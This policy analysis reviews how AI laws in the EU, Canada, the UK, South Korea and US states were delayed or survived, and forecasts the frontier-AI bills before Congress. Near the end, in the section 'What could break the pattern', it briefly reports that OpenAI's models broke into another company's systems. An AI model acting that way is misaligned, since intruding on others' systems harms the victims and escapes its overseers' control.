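The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its broadest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and education, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow human oversight. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products a year later.

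In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its stated reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. European standards bodies had indeed missed their deadlines. Large European companies had also asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the Trump administration had criticized European technology rules all year.

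The original proposal, described in CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, would have started the duties six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidelines were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Legislators dropped this condition and turned the final deadlines into fixed start dates of December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products (Leaseurope, 2026). Companies now know when the duties start, but they will get the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

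According to Cooley (2026), the final text appeared on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. Besides loosening the act, it added new prohibited uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office, which supervises the act, a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). No court was involved. Europe had elected a more conservative parliament in 2024, but Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed the delay.

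#### The duties that held

Since August 2, 2025, the same act has required companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

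The European companies that asked for a pause wanted it to cover these duties too. The Commission refused, and the Omnibus later left the duties largely unchanged. Developers got time to adjust because the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that the AI Office's full enforcement role stayed on schedule although the high-risk dates moved.

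The duties for general-purpose models and those for high-risk systems make a useful comparison because the same politicians dealt with both at the same time. But the two sets differed in readiness as well as breadth. Experts finished a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and most leading developers signed at least part of it, although Meta refused. Makers of high-risk systems had no finished standards to follow. If those standards had arrived on time, the European Commission would have lost its best argument for delaying the high-risk duties.

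### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill that also rewrote privacy law. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue for the worst breaches. It left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations. Businesses and civil society groups complained that this made the act too vague to judge, and that the government had consulted too little before introducing it.

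The minister offered extensive amendments in late 2023, but the bill was still in committee on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. His Liberal Party, which had proposed the act, won the election in April, but the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, chose not to revive it in its old form and said he would put less emphasis on regulation. The earlier delay had left the bill at risk from a suspension of Parliament, much as slow federal rules in the United States are at risk when a new president takes office.

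In the United Kingdom, the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and won that July's election. Ministers planned a bill to make companies' voluntary agreements on safety testing legally binding. They postponed it several times, first to consult further and later to consider a broader bill that would also cover copyright. British newspapers reported that ministers also wanted to avoid a conflict with the Trump administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies. Labour has remained in power but does not appear to have introduced the bill.

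The British proposal would have affected very few companies, and no court or hostile government blocked it. Ministers never published a text, so nobody can tell which of its duties, if any, caused it to stall.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act, a broad AI law, almost unanimously on December 26, 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Lee Jae-myung, from the rival party, won the presidency the following June, and the act took effect as scheduled on January 22, 2026.

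South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with certain AI systems and to label AI-generated content. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and lending must manage its risks and have people oversee it. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations have further safety duties.

Lee's party already controlled the legislature that passed the act, which helps explain why it survived a change of president. The penalties are also small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year. Unlike the US Commerce Department, which refused to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Korean government supported its law and meant to enforce it later. But the act's durability will not face a real test until Korea begins to fine companies.

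### Causes that federal agencies do not share

The clearest difference from US federal policy is the effect of elections. A change of president left most of the Biden administration's AI proposals to officials who did not want them. In Colorado, California, the United Kingdom and Canada, the party that had proposed or passed a measure was still in power when leaders vetoed, cut or shelved it. Frequent reversal by a new party is therefore largely a US federal problem, although a new government could later reverse a Korean or British law too.

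Doubts about an agency's legal authority are also mostly a federal problem. Legislatures can give regulators any powers the constitution allows, so xAI and the Justice Department had to make constitutional arguments against Colorado. Industry opposition appears almost everywhere, as does a gap between passing a law and working out what it requires. That gap contributed to the failure of Canada's act and was the EU's reason for delay.

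Pressure from the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI regulation, was a common factor in several of these cases. Officials in US states and other countries had to consider possible lawsuits or trade disputes with the administration. Some of these laws might have survived if it had supported them. This pressure cannot explain Newsom's veto, which came before Trump was elected in 2024.

### Narrow coverage or light duties

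Supporters of laws such as SB 53 often argue that narrow transparency duties on a few large developers last longer than broad duties on the many companies that use AI. The table sorts the measures by whom they cover and what they require. A measure counts as light if it mainly requires disclosure or carries only small penalties.

| Measure | Coverage | Duties | Outcome by December 2026 | Courts or change of government |
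|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 law | Broad | Heavy | Delayed, then replaced before it started | Lawsuit paused enforcement |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Broad | Light | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Further challenge possible |
| California, SB 1047 | Narrow | Heavy | Vetoed | Neither |
| California, SB 53 | Narrow | Light | In force since January 1, 2026 | Neither |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed | Narrow | Light | Due to start January 1, 2027 | Neither |
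| Illinois, SB 315 | Narrow | Light, plus audits | Enacted | Neither |
| EU, AI Liability Directive | Broad | Heavy | Withdrawn | New parliament, same Commission president |
| EU, high-risk duties | Broad | Heavy | Delayed to 2027 and 2028 | New parliament, same Commission president |
| EU, general-purpose models | Narrow | Heavy for the largest models | In force | Survived the new parliament |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | Broad | Heavy | Died in committee | New prime minister, same party |
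| United Kingdom, frontier bill | Narrow | Apparently heavy | Never introduced | Neither |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Broad | Light, because of small fines | In force, fines suspended | Survived a change of president |

Four of the six narrow measures became law and have kept their main duties and dates, compared with two of the six broad ones. The difference between light and heavy measures is much larger, with all five light measures holding so far and only one of the seven heavy ones. SB 1047 and the British bill failed despite covering few companies, while Korea's act and Colorado's second law passed despite covering many.

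The numbers are only suggestive, because several light laws are copies of one another, two of them have not taken effect, and it is easier to call a law light after it has passed. Illinois's law could reasonably count as heavy because of its audits. That would change the totals to four of four and two of eight, but the pattern would remain.

The California bills are stronger evidence because little changed between them except the requirements. Both covered only the largest developers. The second became law after legislators removed most of the requirements other than that companies describe and follow their own plans.

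Many leading developers already published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, which supports the argument that transparency laws last because they demand little. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires proven capabilities and verified compliance. Bullock, who thinks a light approach was right, cites xAI as an example of its limits. The company complies by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

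Brookings presents SB 53's modest scope as a strategy for using structured transparency to build evidence for later regulation. The act goes further than voluntary promises because a developer that breaks its own published framework or lies about its risks can now face a penalty. It also makes it harder for a company to stop publishing when its competitors stop. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, so the act could in time lead to vaguer frameworks. Researchers could check this by comparing successive versions of each company's framework.

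The EU's duties on general-purpose models are the best evidence that demanding AI laws can last. Developers of the largest models have to test them and reduce the risks they find, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties survived a year of lobbying, but the Commission has been able to impose fines only since August, and most leading developers had already agreed in the code of practice to do much of what the duties require.

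Lead time may also explain why some duties were postponed and others were not. SB 53 took effect 94 days after Newsom signed it. Developers of general-purpose models in Europe and companies in South Korea each had about a year. Colorado gave companies 625 days and the EU gave makers of stand-alone high-risk systems two years, and legislators postponed both sets of duties before they began. A long wait gives opponents more chances to reopen a law. But companies also need longer to prepare for heavy duties, so a legislature that shortened the wait might face stronger demands for delay.

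Illinois's audit requirement could help show whether California's SB 53 succeeded because it covers few developers or because it requires little of them. The audits apply to the same few developers but are more demanding than SB 53. If the requirement stays in force through its first years and auditors apply real scrutiny, narrow coverage probably gives a law some protection even when its requirements are heavier. If legislators repeal it, or auditors approve whatever their clients write, SB 53's success will look more like a result of how little it requires.

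## What the record predicts for the frontier-AI bills before Congress

Congress could pass a statute that settles many of the legal doubts that have hampered federal AI rules. By early December 2026, members had written several bills on frontier AI, but Congress had enacted none. Any bill this Congress leaves unfinished expires on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and may change it again.

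### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in early June 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety information and undergo private audits, protected whistleblowers, and given the Commerce Department's AI testing center a basis in statute.

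In return, states would have lost some of their power over AI developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those displaced. State laws on products already in use, such as companion chatbots, would have survived. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written, but said a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

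On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and put heavier duties on larger companies:

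- Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with Commerce and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed private verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether its precautions were adequate.

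The June draft had allowed 15 days for incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no actual harm. For example, a developer that lost control of a model would have to report it even if no harm resulted.

The government would need much stronger grounds to stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict one that posed an imminent risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. A final order would last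 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after a new finding of risk. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could review a final order. Before a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

The July bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would have to give written reasons and notify Congress within three days. Neither requirement applied to its June letter to Anthropic. But Commerce could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction. The June letter was also in effect for only 18 days, and a provisional order that short would end before the developer could bring an ordinary lawsuit.

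### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its threshold for blocking a model is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary block a model first, and a court may review the order later. Anthropic's draft would instead leave the decision to a judge in Washington, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

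Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim depends on how much power the government now has to stop models. Commerce's letter stopped two, but on a doubtful legal basis. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* noted that the draft would effectively leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act's exclusive procedure would do much the same, so this is not a reason to prefer that bill. After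 the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### The December bills

By December 4, Congress had three serious frontier-AI bills to consider, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

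Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Companies may already behave as if they need approval, but the June testing framework is voluntary.

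The SAFE AI Act is, in their view, the strongest of the three bills. It is also the only one with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for certain unintended actions their models took against others. The Commerce Department's testing center could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research.

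None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that as recently as September, Senate negotiators had combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. Dropping preemption of state laws may have reduced Republican support. Obernolte, who had long wanted preemption, is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking.

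The first table compares the texts from before the November elections.

| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity of delegated power | Clear on licensing auditors and running a testing center | Clear on licensing and emergency orders, vague on what counts as adequate safety | Clear but narrow, limited to listed risks |
| Left to later rules | Apparently much of the audit system | Minimum standards for safety frameworks, licensing of verifiers | Apparently little |
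| Deadlines | Testing center within 60 days | Rules within 180 days, many duties after one year | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | No separate emergency power | Commerce Secretary, by provisional and then final order | A judge |
| Funding | $100 million a year authorized | Fees to cover registration only | Companies may pay evaluators |
| State laws | Laws on model development displaced for three years | Laws on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports displaced indefinitely | Some displaced |
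| Court review | No separate section | After a final order, in Washington, D.C. | Before a model is blocked |

The second table covers the December bills. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss funding or court review for these bills, and they give deadlines only for the SAFE AI Act.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | Overseeing private verifiers | Setting safety standards, testing models inside companies, limiting growth in capabilities | Licensing advanced models |
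| Left to later rules | Probably less, with no binding safety standards to write | Probably most, including the standards | Probably the criteria for a license |
| Deadlines | – | Emergency power almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | – |
| Who can block a model | The new regulator or its department | Commerce Secretary | The regulator, by refusing approval |
| State laws | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay |

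### A calendar example

Most duties under the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after enactment. If Congress enacted a law with the same delay on July 1, 2027, its main duties would begin on January 1, 2029, 19 days before the next president takes office.

The rules that spell out those duties would face an earlier deadline, the opening of the Congressional Review Act's lookback window. The date depends on how many days Congress meets in 2028. The table assumes August 16, the same date as in 2024. It also assumes the full 90 days for each of the two White House reviews, 30 days for public comment, and 60 days for Commerce to read the comments and revise the text.

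| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2027 | Congress enacts the law |
| November 20, 2027 | Last day for Commerce to send its draft rules to the White House |
| February 18, 2028 | Last day to publish the proposal |
| August 16, 2028 | Rules submitted from now on are exposed to cancellation |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential election |
| January 1, 2029 | Main duties begin |
| January 20, 2029 | New president takes office |

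Commerce would have 142 days to write its draft rules. The department took 317 days after Biden's executive order to propose a much simpler reporting rule. The fastest of the three finished AI rules, on model cards for health software, took about 270 days from proposal to final text. If both stages took that long, Commerce would issue the final rules in early February 2029, after the presidential inauguration.

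If Congress cancelled the rules, any duty written into the statute itself would remain, and Commerce would get an extra year to meet a statutory deadline for the rules. But the Congressional Review Act bars agencies from reissuing substantially the same rules, so companies could sue over the second version.

The risk of cancellation also depends on who wins the next elections. The Trump administration would write these rules, so a Republican successor would have little reason to cancel them. A Democratic president and Congress might consider the rules too weak, but cancelling them could make it harder to issue stronger ones on the same subject, so they would probably prefer to amend the existing ones.

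The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a different timing problem. If Congress enacted it on July 1, 2027, developers would have to publish safety frameworks a year later, about four months before the 2028 election. But the largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take the work, and if Commerce never licensed one, they would never have to. For the hiring requirement to take effect by inauguration day in January 2029, Commerce would have to grant that license by January 20, 2028, only 23 days after its deadline for writing the licensing rules.

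### What a statute would fix

A new statute would largely solve the problem of weak legal authority, because every bill here specifies the power it grants and who holds it. The FRONTIER Act would also give Commerce considerable discretion, because it defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as a comparison of a model's benefits and risks.

A statute is also much harder to undo than a rule or an executive order. A president cannot revoke it, and opponents would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and repeal it. Deadlines for Commerce's rules would help too, because courts can enforce the deadlines.

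Duties that need no further government action offer the best protection. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish frameworks by a fixed date, whether or not Commerce had written its rules. The penalty is up to $1 million a day, or up to $365 million for a year of noncompliance. A friendly administration might not collect, but the next one could, so a careful company would probably comply, especially since publishing a framework costs far less than the penalty.

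The July bill would let state attorneys general sue for penalties themselves, which would make it harder for a president to suspend the law by press release, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion Rule. But they would first have to opt in under procedures that the bill says the Under Secretary "may" write. An uncooperative official could delay those procedures and then argue that no state had properly opted in. Congress could prevent this by letting states opt in by letter.

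### What a statute would leave unsolved

The law would still depend on the officials who carry it out. Courts seldom force an agency to enforce a law, and an agency may not write a rule promptly even when Congress orders it to. Commerce would probably write the first frontier rules under an administration that has preferred voluntary agreements, so slow or weak implementation in 2027 and 2028 is at least as serious a risk as reversal in 2029.

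Funding is another weakness. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the testing center, compared with its current $15 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The July bill authorizes no money, and its fees cover only the cost of registration. The new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules with whatever staff the Commerce Department could spare. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that Congress should invest heavily in the testing center's technical capacity while leaving licensing and enforcement to other officials.

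Under the SAFE AI Act, budget cuts would mean fewer evaluators and weaker testing, and companies that dislike oversight would have little reason to complain. Under the MONITOR Act, cuts would delay the approvals companies need before releasing their models, so companies would have a strong reason to lobby for more funding. However, an overwhelmed licensing regulator might start approving models with little scrutiny to clear the backlog.

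Private verification could also take longer than its supporters expect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government must do the checking at first. The MONITOR Act and both versions of the FRONTIER Act rely on private verifiers, but the SAFE AI Act mostly avoids the problem by using government staff.

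The July bill also risks becoming outdated. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

Congress might also weaken the law before it takes effect, as legislators did in Colorado and the European Union. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait would give opponents time to push for such changes. Its supporters could reduce the risk by starting the simplest duties, such as incident reporting, within a few months and keeping the long wait only for duties that need new standards.

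On balance, a statute would do much more to keep duties legally in force than to ensure that anyone applies them. It would help most with duties that Congress spells out in full, and least with those that depend on the Commerce Department to write standards or license someone.

### What could break the pattern

The record comes mostly from years when AI had caused few public emergencies, but that changed in 2026. Days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems, legislators unveiled a bill to let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same week, but they had developed it from their June draft, so the incident cannot have been its main cause.

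AI incidents have so far led to more bills than laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A worse incident could force a vote, but regulators would not necessarily write the resulting rules any faster. The 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act within two years, and that act required the home-valuation standards that regulators took so long to write.

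Public opinion may help a law more after it passes. In a poll that Transformer published in December, voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. If that mood lasts, a new president would lose more support by refusing to enforce a frontier-AI law than by dropping an obscure rule on data brokers. But polls on a single issue are a weak guide to votes, and the next presidential election is almost two years away.

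The Democratic victory in Congress makes a strong bill more likely to get a hearing and a vote. It also gives supporters some control over Commerce's budget, which would matter for years after enactment. But they still need Trump's signature, or enough Republicans to override a veto. Trump's position is less predictable than it was in 2025, because the White House has since demanded incident reports from AI companies and signed an accord that raises the possibility of turning its safety checks into law. A bill that wrote the accord's audits into law would be easier for Trump to sign than one that let Commerce limit the growth of AI capabilities.

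### Conditional predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the record, not findings of any source. The percentages are rough judgments.

| If | Then | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trump has not backed a specific bill by July 2027 | Congress enacts no binding frontier-AI law that year | 85% |
| Congress enacts a frontier-AI law by the end of 2028 | It leaves out the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities | 85% |
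| A law enacted in mid-2027 leaves its main safety standards to Commerce | Commerce does not finish them by August 16, 2028 | 75% |
| A law enacted in mid-2027 makes verification wait for Commerce to license private verifiers | No developer is legally required to have one by inauguration day 2029 | 80% |
| A law enacted in mid-2027 spells out duties to publish frameworks and report incidents | Those duties are still law at the end of 2030 | 90% |
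| The same law passes | Federal officials suspend those duties for all companies at some point before the end of 2030 | 15% |
| Commerce submits frontier-AI rules after August 16, 2028, and a Democrat wins the presidency | Congress cancels them | 10% |
| An agency requires a license for every frontier release without a new statute | A court blocks the rule or the agency drops it within two years | 90% |

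The second prediction rests mainly on what happened in the states and abroad, where heavy duties rarely survived intact. It could easily be wrong if AI causes a disaster, or if leading developers ask for such limits because each fears that its rivals will not slow down voluntarily.

The cancellation estimate is low because Congress cancelled few of the major Biden-era rules it could have cancelled after the 2024 election, and because Democrats would probably rather amend weak rules than cancel them. Frontier-AI rules would be more controversial than most, which is a reason for a somewhat higher estimate.

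Commerce could finish the safety standards before the deadline by reusing work from its testing center, or the standards that companies must draft under the White House accord by the end of January 2027. The prediction about these standards will be the easiest to check early, because the White House publishes the date on which it receives each draft rule. If Congress passes a law in mid-2027 and Commerce has sent the White House no draft by late November, the standards will probably miss the August 2028 cutoff.
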